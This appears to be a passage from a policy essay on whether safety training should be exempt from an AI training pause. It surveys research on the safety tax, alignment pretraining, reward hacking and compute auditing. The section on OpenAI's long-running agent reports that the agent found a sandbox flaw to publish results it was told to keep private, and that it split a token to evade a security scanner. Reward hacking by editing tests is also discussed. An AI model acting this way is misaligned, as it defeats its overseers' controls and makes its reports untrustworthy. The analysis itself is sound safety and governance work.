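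*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features linked to reasoning that were not noticeably active early in RL but were by the end. The paper treats this as direct evidence of new abilities, but the evidence seems weaker than that, because a feature might also appear when a model starts using an old ability more often. Length of training also matters. In the study of the 29 school problems, researchers continued RL for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, and accuracy rose from 30% to 41%. They called part of this a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning.

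*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes the sensible middle position that RL mostly sharpens abilities on tasks where the original model already succeeds, but may produce new ones on tasks at the edge of what it can do. Whether RL creates new abilities was still disputed in October 2026, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Most experiments on this question used small models and short training runs, so they are a poor guide to the largest RL runs at companies such as OpenAI.

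Preference data can also improve a model's abilities by drawing on other models' answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of openly published models, reports that training a model to imitate a 32-billion-parameter model's answers had stopped helping. Using DPO to train it to prefer those answers to ones from a much weaker model then made it considerably better at mathematics and programming, and a better starting point for later RL. Nobody had to judge whether any answer was harmful. Preference training can also make behaviour worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that an Olmo 3 model was more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after the DPO stage as before it.

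### What counts as a gain during a pause

Supporters of an exemption could use the findings of Yue and colleagues to argue that a developer gains very little from preference training. If a model already had an ability when the pause began, preference training only makes that ability easier to reach. Anyone with the weights could draw it out in a few days once the pause ended, and users can already draw out some of it with a good prompt, which a pause on training wouldn't prevent. On this view, only pre-training, imitation of stronger models and perhaps very long RL runs would raise the limit of what models can do.

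Opponents would count any rise in what people can actually get a model to do as a capability gain. This seems the better measure for most of the dangers that a pause is meant to address. A model that succeeds once in sixty-four attempts is as useful as one that succeeds on its first only if a person or program can identify the success. A program can check the answers to a mathematics problem, and an attacker can see which break-in worked. But reliability matters most for an agent that has to act unnoticed, which may get only one attempt, and for an agent working on AI research for days, which has to get a long series of steps right.

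The same findings should also lower expectations of what safety training achieves. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies them to refusals: if RL only changes how often a model uses its abilities, safety training makes harmful answers rarer but leaves the model able to produce them, and the right trigger can bring them back. Anyone who dismisses the gain in usefulness because the model already had the ability should also discount the gain in safety, because the model still has the harmful ability.

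### Exempting preference training as a whole

An exemption for all preference training would therefore be far too broad. It would have covered the training of InstructGPT, which people preferred to a model more than a hundred times its size, and Olmo 3's training in mathematics and programming. A developer could keep improving a newly pre-trained model throughout the pause, just as it could if the pause applied only to pre-training.

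Exempting preference training from a pause would add less to the usefulness of models already in use than to that of new ones, because models in use have already gained much of what this training can offer. Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns once a model's answers score highly, although they also kept improving their assistant with fresh comparisons about once a week. The smaller gain is a reason to be more lenient about repairs to released models than about training a new one.

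A ban on all preference training would go too far, since it would stop harmlessness tuning. Officials also can't just allow harmlessness comparisons and forbid helpfulness ones, because a model trained on harmlessness alone learns to refuse too much. They could instead restrict the prompts. In the worked example, the developer needs the helpfulness score to stop the model from refusing the ransomware question, but doesn't need the spreadsheet question at all. A safety run could use dangerous requests and innocent ones that look dangerous, and leave out ordinary work. *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes a reward that would suit such a run. It favours refusing harmful requests, gives nothing for refusing harmless ones, and scores the quality of the remaining answers.

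This would remove most of the direct practice at useful tasks. It might not remove all of the benefit, since Anthropic's large models got better at programming after preference training that contained almost no code.

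## Whether narrower safety training adds capability

Training a whole assistant mixes safety with usefulness, but a developer can also train a model to correct a single fault. It can teach the model to refuse harmful requests, think about safety rules before answering, be honest, or stop cheating on tasks. If this narrower training also made models better at programming or research, even an exemption limited to it would weaken a pause. The evidence varies widely by type of training. Refusal training tends to make models somewhat worse at other things, but OpenAI fixed one safety problem in 2026 by improving a useful ability.

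### Refusal training and the safety tax

Refusal training need not teach a model new facts or methods, and it can make the model less capable. The loss of general ability from safety training is called the safety tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that other researchers had made by training a general-purpose model on examples of step-by-step reasoning. That training made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much readier to answer harmful questions. The team then trained it to imitate refusals of 1,000 harmful requests, in five passes through the examples. In one version of the examples, the same short piece of thinking came before every refusal, while in the other, each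 refusal followed long reasoning about the request.

| Model (scores in %) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Mathematics (MATH500) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

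Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost more than it had gained from reasoning training. With reasoned refusals, it lost only seven points but still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. On the science test, two other 32-billion-parameter models each lost about 15 points after training on short refusals. After training on reasoned refusals, one lost a single point, while the other lost eight and became no safer.

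It is doubtful that the model forgot its mathematics after only ten minutes of training on eight chips. It may have learned to think less instead. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the loss came from training a model on text unlike its own. They repeated the short-refusal experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, and its average reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the refusals in its own words, the score fell only to 48.7%, and the model was nearly as safe as with the original refusals. So most of the original loss came from the form of the examples. Another set of safety examples left the model with 4.3% on a test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would get about 10%, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

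Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. The model could evidently already distinguish these requests from harmless ones and needed little more than the examples to start refusing them.

Reinforcement learning does less damage. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two standard RL methods that rewarded a model only for safe answers. In models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, average scores for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell by one to four points. These results don't suggest that learning to refuse makes a model more capable.

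Refusal training alone can make a model refuse too often, though. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a model that had refused 5% of harmless questions that looked dangerous refused 48% after safety training. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the rate to 22%, but the reward for those examples depended partly on how correct and helpful the answers were. Refusal training therefore tends to be accompanied by a little ordinary training in usefulness.

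### Reasoning about safety rules

A developer can also train a model to work out what a request is for, and whether the rules allow it, before answering. This is practice at reasoning, so it might preserve or even improve general ability.

The results for imitation training are mixed, and including reasoning in the examples does not by itself protect a model's scores. When Xie and colleagues used examples that reasoned from written safety policies, the average score fell from 57.8% to 40.7%, a much smaller drop than with short refusals. But another set of examples, which took the model through understanding the problem, assessing the harm and choosing a response, lowered the score to 21.1%.

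Other researchers have reduced the loss of reasoning ability from safety training or dispute that it is necessary. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a better balance of safety and reasoning when a model generates its own safety examples. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also reports that imitation training harms reasoning, but that RL on the model's reasoning improved both safety and reasoning in models of up to 8 billion parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier work that the remedies still leave a slight loss.

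Sun and colleagues tested their own remedy on models of up to 671 billion parameters. They define the tax as

max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after),

so a model that improves has a tax of zero. That suits a developer who is worried about losses. An official enforcing a pause would also need to know about gains, which this definition hides.

Their method rewards a model for assessing the danger in its reasoning, for keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, for making the two agree, and for offering something useful when it refuses. At each step, the program calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety, *s*, and another that would improve reasoning, *g*. If the two conflict, meaning that their product *s·g* is negative, it replaces the safety change with

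*s*′ = *s* − (*s·g* / |*g*|²) *g*.

In a toy model with two weights, if *g* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−3, 4), then *s·g* is −3 and *s*′ is (0, 4). The program removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning and keeps the rest. This protects reasoning only approximately, because the method relies on each step being small.

The average general score rose by about 1.5 points in the smallest model, fell by 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter model and rose by 0.5 in the 14-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44% to 93%, but its score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, so Sun and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say the method effectively eliminates the tax. The 671-billion-parameter model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

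The method poses a difficulty for a pause because Sun and colleagues kept the loss so small by including mathematics and programming problems in each run and rewarding the model for solving them. When they left these problems out, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on a mathematics test and 30.1% instead of 33.7% on the coding test. An exemption that allowed this method would therefore allow RL on mathematics and code, and a developer could easily do more of it than was needed to offset the loss. In principle, the developer could use the problems only to calculate *g* and correct the safety change, without also training the model to solve them. An exemption could require this, or require the developer to accept a small loss.

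### Alignment pretraining

Safety training can also start during pre-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns how an AI behaves partly from what people have written about AI. They pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI systems. For one model, about 1% of the text consisted of invented articles, stories and research papers in which an AI has a tempting opportunity to misbehave but chooses not to.

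They then put each model in thousands of imaginary situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the invented documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions the researchers had written no documents for, the rates were 40% and 6%. Removing most text about AI helped less, leaving misaligned choices at 31%. Most of the benefit survived post-training. When both models had the same post-training and a prompt asking for good behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on the invented documents 9%.

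Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the researchers added the documents. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. Some individual losses were larger, including a fall from 85% to 74% on easy science questions when the documents were present throughout. Adding them late slightly improved scores in school mathematics. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each version, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The models were also far too small to act as agents, and choosing the right option in a story is an easier test than behaving well during a long task.

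Even for such a small model, a full run of this kind takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval. But Tice and colleagues got much of the benefit by training on an extra billion tokens at the end of pre-training, half of them from the invented documents. That takes only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that had seen such documents throughout.

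A developer could therefore add alignment pretraining to an existing model during a pause without repeating all of pre-training. If it followed the same order as the experiment, however, it would then have to repeat post-training, including any RL for coding and mathematics. Those later stages add capability even if the added documents do not.

### Safety tests that rise with capability

The experiments so far changed one model at a time. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities compared 26 chat models to see whether more capable models score better on safety tests anyway. They gave the models ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and combined the results into one capability score, using the weights that best captured the differences between the models. Then they calculated the correlation between the models'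 rankings on this score and on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
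| CrowS-Pairs | Shows little stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful or power-seeking choices in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely followed capability. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could use such tests for "safetywashing", presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They suggested that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves may not.

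These correlations show which safety scores a developer can raise by making its model more capable overall, but they don't measure what safety training does to a model. An exemption for any training that raised a model's ETHICS score, for example, would cover a great deal of capability training. More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, so a developer has to do something more specific to improve jailbreak resistance.

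A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, objected that the correlations might only reflect how companies had developed models in the past. Newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety training. If companies started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the figure for biological weapons would change. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations were not causal and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical first indication of which safety problems will persist as models improve.

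Later studies have found parts of the same pattern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models and found similar results for models released before and after October 2024. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another, though the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Results on tests of refusal and over-refusal were not closely related to capability, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

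Some of this separateness may come from how researchers score the tests. Desai and colleagues found that two tests were more likely to agree if they used the same scoring method than if they covered the same subject. One multiple-choice refusal test produced model rankings closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests that used an AI judge.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied agents. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, scores on two knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With about 40 models, the correlation for jailbreaks rose to 0.34 and the one for blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, though both changes could be chance. Models from different companies often had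 similar knowledge but quite different safety scores, which suggests that a developer's choices matter a good deal. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when Wang and colleagues had 18 models. The weaker correlations in the 2024 study, which had 26 models, deserve similar caution.

### Honesty and reward hacking

Some of what is called honesty training is hard to distinguish from capability training. If a model gives fewer false answers because it knows more, it has become more capable. That is probably why TruthfulQA scores correlate so closely with capability.

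Calibration is easier to separate from capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 between accuracy and a direct measure of calibration, but 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, which people also use to measure calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as one and a wrong answer as zero. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21, while one with 90% for both scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the second scores better only because it is right more often. An exemption for calibration training would therefore have to use the direct measure.

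An agent that is honest about its own work, for example by saying that its program failed the tests, isn't necessarily better at programming than one that hides the failure. The correlation for sycophancy suggests that models won't become honest in this way just by becoming more capable. But training a model to report its failures also gives it practice at finding them.

Training against reward hacking is probably more closely tied to capability. Suppose a coding model solves its task properly in 10% of attempts, and in another 30% edits the tests so that they pass. Three quarters of the rewarded attempts are cheats, so RL will mostly teach the model to cheat. If the developer fixes the grader so that cheating gets no reward, every rewarded attempt is a real solution. The same RL run then makes the model more trustworthy and teaches it more about programming.

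A developer could avoid some of this by training on tasks that can't be solved without cheating, where the model should say that it cannot do what the user asked. The model would get less practice at solving problems, but it might learn only to give up on tasks of that kind and keep cheating on others.

### OpenAI's long-running agent

The hardest case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. It also caused trouble inside OpenAI because it kept trying where earlier models would have given up.

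In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the public benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one, and submitted the results to GitHub. After incidents like this, OpenAI suspended access to the model.

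One of the repairs was to train the model to remember instructions better. OpenAI had found that its models became worse at remembering them during long tasks. After this training, the model stayed aligned for longer.

This was safety training, since OpenAI did it to keep the model within its limits, but it was also capability training. An agent that still retains an instruction not to publish anything after ten hours of work will also retain instructions about which files to change and how to format the report. A developer can leave spreadsheet questions out of harmlessness tuning, but it can hardly train a model to retain only prohibitions. OpenAI published no figures for how much the training improved safety or performance on long tasks.

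Better memory would not have prevented every incident. In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner, so it had not lost track of the restriction. OpenAI also introduced new tests and a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. The company saw no serious evasion of its safeguards in the first weeks after restoring access, but it isn't possible to say how much the memory training contributed. During a training pause, a developer could still use such a monitor and repeat the instructions to the model at intervals.

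The alignment methods that OpenAI extended across its training in August, such as honesty training and better reward models, aim more at what a model is inclined to do. OpenAI also added training on actions that could harm outside systems. Teaching an agent to leave other people's files alone should add less general ability than improving its memory. However, OpenAI applied these methods within its RL runs and did not publish separate measurements of their contributions.

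### Ranking by closeness to capability

The table starts with the kind of safety training that seems least tied to capability.

| Kind of training | Evidence | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal training | RL for safe answers alone cost one to four points (Sun and colleagues); imitating short refusals cost far more (Huang and colleagues) | Small open models; harmless examples may add some usefulness |
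| 2. Alignment pretraining | Average ability fell by two to four points (Tice and colleagues) | One run per version, on small models; post-training has to follow |
| 3. Reasoning about safety rules | Results range from large losses (Xie and colleagues) to gains (*Beyond SFT*) | Some gains may come from added mathematics and coding problems |
| 4. Honesty training | Calibration is nearly independent of accuracy, but truthfulness tests follow capability (Ren and colleagues) | Comparisons between models, not training experiments |
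| 5. Training against reward hacking | A grader that rejects cheating makes RL teach real solutions | An argument from how RL works, with no measured effect |
| 6. Memory for instructions | The model stayed aligned for longer because a useful ability improved (OpenAI) | No figures for the size of either effect |

The top and bottom of this ranking are more certain than the middle. Honesty training could move up or down several places depending on whether a developer trains for calibration, accurate reports or factual knowledge. Training against reward hacking would move up if most of the tasks it used were impossible.

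Model size could also change the order. Most of the experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than the ones a pause would cover. In Anthropic's early work, preference training reduced the general ability of small models but not of large ones. Refusal training might likewise reduce a frontier model's general ability less than these experiments suggest, or not at all.

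## Whether an auditor can tell safety work from capability research

A ranking like this helps officials only if someone can apply it inside a company. A large AI developer may run thousands of computing jobs, many of them started by AI agents, and its staff know far more about each job than an outsider does. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that outsiders can detect and measure the computing power a company uses, monitor chips to check rules on large training runs, and, if they run the cloud service, see whether a job is training or inference. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. Even an auditor who caught every false description of a job would miss the side effects of honest safety work.

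On 17 November 2026, four researchers published two complementary proposals, one defining capability research and the other describing how to audit it. They designed the proposals for pacing, which would cap capability research rather than ban it, but officials enforcing a pause with a safety exemption would have to make the same judgements.

### What counts as a capabilities activity

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that a law or a voluntary commitment could use to limit computing power. They set three tests for it. Cutting the compute spent on capabilities activities should slow AI progress substantially. That should stay true even if companies adjust or redescribe their work to keep it out of the category. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they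 disagree about how much it really helps capabilities. (Two accountants can agree that a lunch is a business expense without agreeing that it brought in any business.)

The simplest definition that passes all three tests counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exclude "narrow safety activities", "narrow product development" and serving customers from the capability total.

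Larsen and Dean's audit proposal lists the main kinds of capability work as experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any use of models inside the company that supports this work. Data filtering is hard to classify because removing weapons material from pre-training data is safety work, while removing badly written web pages improves the model, and the two could look much alike in a list of workloads.

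Larsen and Dean describe non-capability research as work with minimal side effects on capabilities, but elsewhere they count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Many safety runs would meet the first standard but not the second. For instance, refusal training that includes some harmless questions might make a model very slightly more useful. Larsen and Dean admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't greatly advance capabilities with compute that isn't classed as capability research.

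Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research go uncounted. Under a cap, this does limited harm to safety research, because a company may still do work that counts towards the cap. For example, it could use part of its allowance to train a model to remember instructions. A full pause has no allowance, so the same classification would stop that training.

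They also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible, and most repairs fall into that category. At the rates given earlier, the refusal run of 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP needs about 50 hours on a single H100 chip. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s has 336 million chip-hours in two weeks, so this run would use about 0.000015% of them. Even the long RL run for honesty, at 10²³ FLOP, would use less than 0.01%. Labeling both runs as capability research would make almost no difference to the company.

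A run that uses little compute can still matter a lot, as the RL run that produced InstructGPT did. The rule of thumb is more reliable for a research programme than for a single run, since a small final run usually follows many experiments that also use compute. But a developer that already has a good method could get a useful gain from a run too small for anyone to review.

If the definition proves too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would count narrow safety activities, narrow product development, or both toward the allowance. If safety activities counted, safety research would compete with capability research for the same allowance. In a pause with no allowance, this would mean no safety exemption.

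### From a log entry to a public figure

Larsen and Dean propose that companies keep a log of everything their computers do, classify the entries, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them.

Every entry in the log would record the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. For research jobs, it would also identify the owner, code and datasets. When an AI agent starts a job, the entry would link to that agent and to any agents or jobs that the job then starts. An auditor could then trace a training run back to the conversation in which an agent decided to launch it.

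When a customer uses a model, the company would log the customer's key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the conversation later feeds into training. It would normally also keep the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids it. Entries for the company's own use of its models would be similar, with links to any research jobs the models launched. Entries for monitoring would link to the work being monitored.

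The company would next convert the chip-hours to a common unit. For example, if a newer chip did 2.5 times as much work as an H100, 100 hours on it would count as 250. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs. The company would also estimate how much of its equipment was idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

The result is a short table of shares. Larsen and Dean give one example of a company that is not pacing and another of the same company after it moves compute away from capability research.

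| Use of computing power | Without pacing | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output feeding into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first column is at least plausible. Gan reports that, according to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The figure in the example is 79%. The second column doesn't quite meet the 15% cap on capability research that Larsen and Dean propose. They expect the cap to cause a year's delay, which they think is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use that time to put a more durable system in place.

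The company might publish new figures every two weeks. It would explain its methods, report any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate its own error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category, with larger projects more likely to be selected.

A little probability shows what this sample can do. If a fraction *q* of the compute in the non-capability category really belongs to capability research, the chance that at least one of 30 descriptions comes from it is

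1 − (1 − *q*)³⁰.

For *q* = 10%, the chance is 96%. But a reader also has to recognise such a project from its description. If readers spot only one in five, *q* in effect falls to 2%, and the chance of catching any drops to 45%. Random sampling is good at finding crude, large-scale relabelling but much less good at finding projects that resemble safety work.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see is allocated in the shares the company claims and that the company is using no other compute. An auditor that classified every logged job correctly would still miss a model trained in a data centre it didn't know about.

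Larsen and Dean want penalties for false figures. Companies could start by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial reports or another channel that carries real legal liability. Executives could still lie, and staff could still conspire without their knowledge. But a chief executive who might be held responsible for a false figure has a strong reason to make sure it is right, and is better placed than any outsider to check it.

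### How relabelling could defeat the check

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown against a company determined to get around it. They point out that two of the weaknesses that worry them most, the use of computers outside the company and the misclassification of capability research, don't require deliberate deception. If a research group has to keep its capability share below a target, its members may gradually start describing their work in whatever way helps meet it.

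Mixed training data is probably the most common problem. Suppose 90% of the examples in a run are about refusing harmful requests and 10% are programming tasks. An auditor could count a tenth of the run as capability research, but the programming tasks may account for nearly all of its effect on capabilities. Counting the whole run would be safer, but it would penalise developers who have good reasons for the mixture. Sun and colleagues found that safety training damaged reasoning more when they left out mathematics and programming. Requiring developers to run the two parts separately is a third option, but it would take more compute and might produce a worse model.

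Findings from safety work can also help capability research. Researchers studying why a model cheats may discover that it learns faster from a different order of tasks, and they will still know this when they return to capability research. The proposed log records whether the text of customers' conversations is used in training, but not where an experiment's findings are used.

An auditor could deal with this by reclassifying an experiment if its findings later improve a product. The company would then have to track ideas for months or years, and it might hesitate to use a safety improvement that would push its past figures over the cap. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested making companies publish their safety work. That would remove much of the advantage without any tracing, but it would also give the findings to everyone.

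The AI Futures Project also described a way to keep the research private. Auditors would confirm that a company was using its safety compute for safety, then estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability insights into its frontier models. The government would adjust the required amount of safety compute accordingly. This would address capability gains from honest safety work as well as capability research relabelled as safety. However, the auditors would have to predict the commercial value of a finding before the company had used it, and the people best able to make that prediction are the company's own employees.

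New methods are even harder to classify. An auditor in 2017 who judged preference training by its purpose would have called it safety work, and would not have foreseen its part in ChatGPT. A rule that treated all work on general training methods as capability research would have avoided that mistake, but it would now also cover better reward models and better ways to detect cheating, which are among the tools developers most need for alignment.

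### Five runs, two readings

A company might report five jobs as safety work. The first is refusal tuning for a model already on sale. Refusal training tends to lower general ability, if it has any effect, so most experts would leave it out of the capability total. Some might object to the harmless questions in the data, or say that a chatbot that refuses fewer innocent requests is a better product. The job is so small that the company could agree to count it toward the total.

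A job that does preference training on a mix of harmful requests and ordinary work belongs in the capability total, because the model gets direct practice at being useful. A company might ask the auditor to count only the ordinary prompts, but the prompts alone don't determine how much the model learns about ordinary work. In the ransomware example, one number in a settings file determined how much the same prompts taught the model about spreadsheets.

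RL against reward hacking would divide experts more sharply. A run that rewards only real solutions to programming tasks teaches a model to solve them, so an auditor who judges the run by its effects would call it capability research. A safety researcher could reply that the company would have trained on those tasks anyway, and that only the grader, which catches cheating, is new. That is a good reason to exempt the work on the grader, but not the whole run.

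Training a model to remember instructions looks like safety work after an agent has published results it was told to keep private, but better memory also helps with almost every long task. Westover and Sheffield prefer to overcount capability research, so they would presumably count this training as such, even though OpenAI used it to fix a serious safety problem.

The last job is an interpretability experiment on an existing model. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't by itself make any model more capable, and most experts would call it safety research. They might disagree if the aim were to find unnecessary computation in the model, because the results could help engineers design one that needs less compute.

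The table gives each job an invented share of the company's computing power. An auditor using the strict reading counts any job likely to improve general ability as capability research. An auditor using the lenient reading accepts a job with a sincere safety purpose as safety work, unless it also trains the model directly on ordinary work for customers.

| Job | Share of compute | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
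|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tuning of a released model | 0.1% | Safety | Safety |
| Mixed preference training | 3% | Capability | Capability |
| RL against reward hacking | 5% | Capability | Safety |
| Training to remember instructions | 2% | Capability | Safety |
| Interpretability experiment | 1% | Safety | Safety |
| Undisputed capability research | 8% | Capability | Capability |
| **Total counted as capability** | | **18%** | **11%** |

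With a cap of 15%, this company breaks the rule on one reading and is comfortably under the limit on the other. Nobody has lied, and both auditors have the same complete logs. Their figures differ by seven percentage points solely because of two jobs that were meant to make a model safer. More logging would not resolve the difference, so a workable rule would have to name such cases in advance.

### A 6% error and a 15% cap

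Larsen and Dean argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error in the published figures to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. This forecast rests on argument, and no one has measured the error rate in a trial. They published the proposal quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

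How much the error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the reported figure, a company that reports 15% is using between 14.1% and 15.9%, a small difference. If it is six percentage points of all the company's compute, the true share could be from 9% to 21%, and at the top of that range the company would be doing 40% more capability research than the cap allows. The rest of this calculation uses the second, more worrying interpretation.

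Forty per cent more compute does not necessarily mean 40% faster progress. In Gan's model, the pace of capability research depends on

(research share × total compute)^ε,

where ε measures how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan's main example uses ε = ½, so that halving the share slows research by about 29%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

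(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With labour fixed, 40% more compute makes progress 16% faster by this formula and 18% faster by Gan's. But if AI systems do the research and run on the same computers, the extra compute also adds labour. The two exponents then add up to one, and progress is 40% faster.

These formulas also give a rough idea of what the error could do to the expected delay. Suppose a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research at full speed, and a fixed amount of research stands between it and an intelligence explosion. The delay from cutting the share to *c* per cent is then proportional to

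(64 / *c*)^ε − 1.

If a true share of 15% gives a delay of 12 months, a true share of 21% gives about 8.4 months with ε = ½ and 7.5 months with ε = 1. A company that exploited the whole error could therefore shorten the delay by about four months. Most of the delay would remain, but this sketch leaves out a lot, including the growth of total compute and how better models speed up later research.

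Officials could set the reported cap at 9%, which would keep the true share within 15% even in the worst case. An honest company would then lose two fifths of its permitted research, including any safety work that counts as capability research.

The same error is larger relative to the exemption itself. In the reallocation example, other research and development gets 11% of compute, and six percentage points is more than half of that. If all of the error came from relabelling, most of the supposed safety research could be capability research, and about 16 of the 30 sampled descriptions would come from mislabelled projects. Any competent reader would notice crude relabelling on that scale, but could miss a large amount of mixed work like that in the five-run example.

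A full pause leaves less room for error than a cap. If the permitted share of capability research is zero and the auditor misses six percentage points, a company whose share used to be 64% could continue at about 31% of its former pace with ε = ½, or 9% with ε = 1. The formulas are unreliable this far from normal conditions, and a company could hide some compute even if the pause had no exemption. Still, an audit accurate enough to make a 15% cap worthwhile might not be accurate enough to enforce a pause that exempts a large amount of safety research. One solution is to keep the exempted share of compute small, which limits how much capability research a company can relabel as safety work, however much the auditor misses.

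### What embedded evaluators could see

An auditor could learn from logs who owned a job, what code it ran and what data it used, but not why the company approved it. Embedded evaluators, the outside experts with roughly an employee's access, could learn the reason by reading planning documents, attending meetings and talking to staff.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations. Their access to internal processes, systems and data would be comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Their tasks would include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring figures such as the allocation of compute, one of three measurements Anthropic has begun to publish. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators and notes that the White House Accord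 on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps industry-wide.

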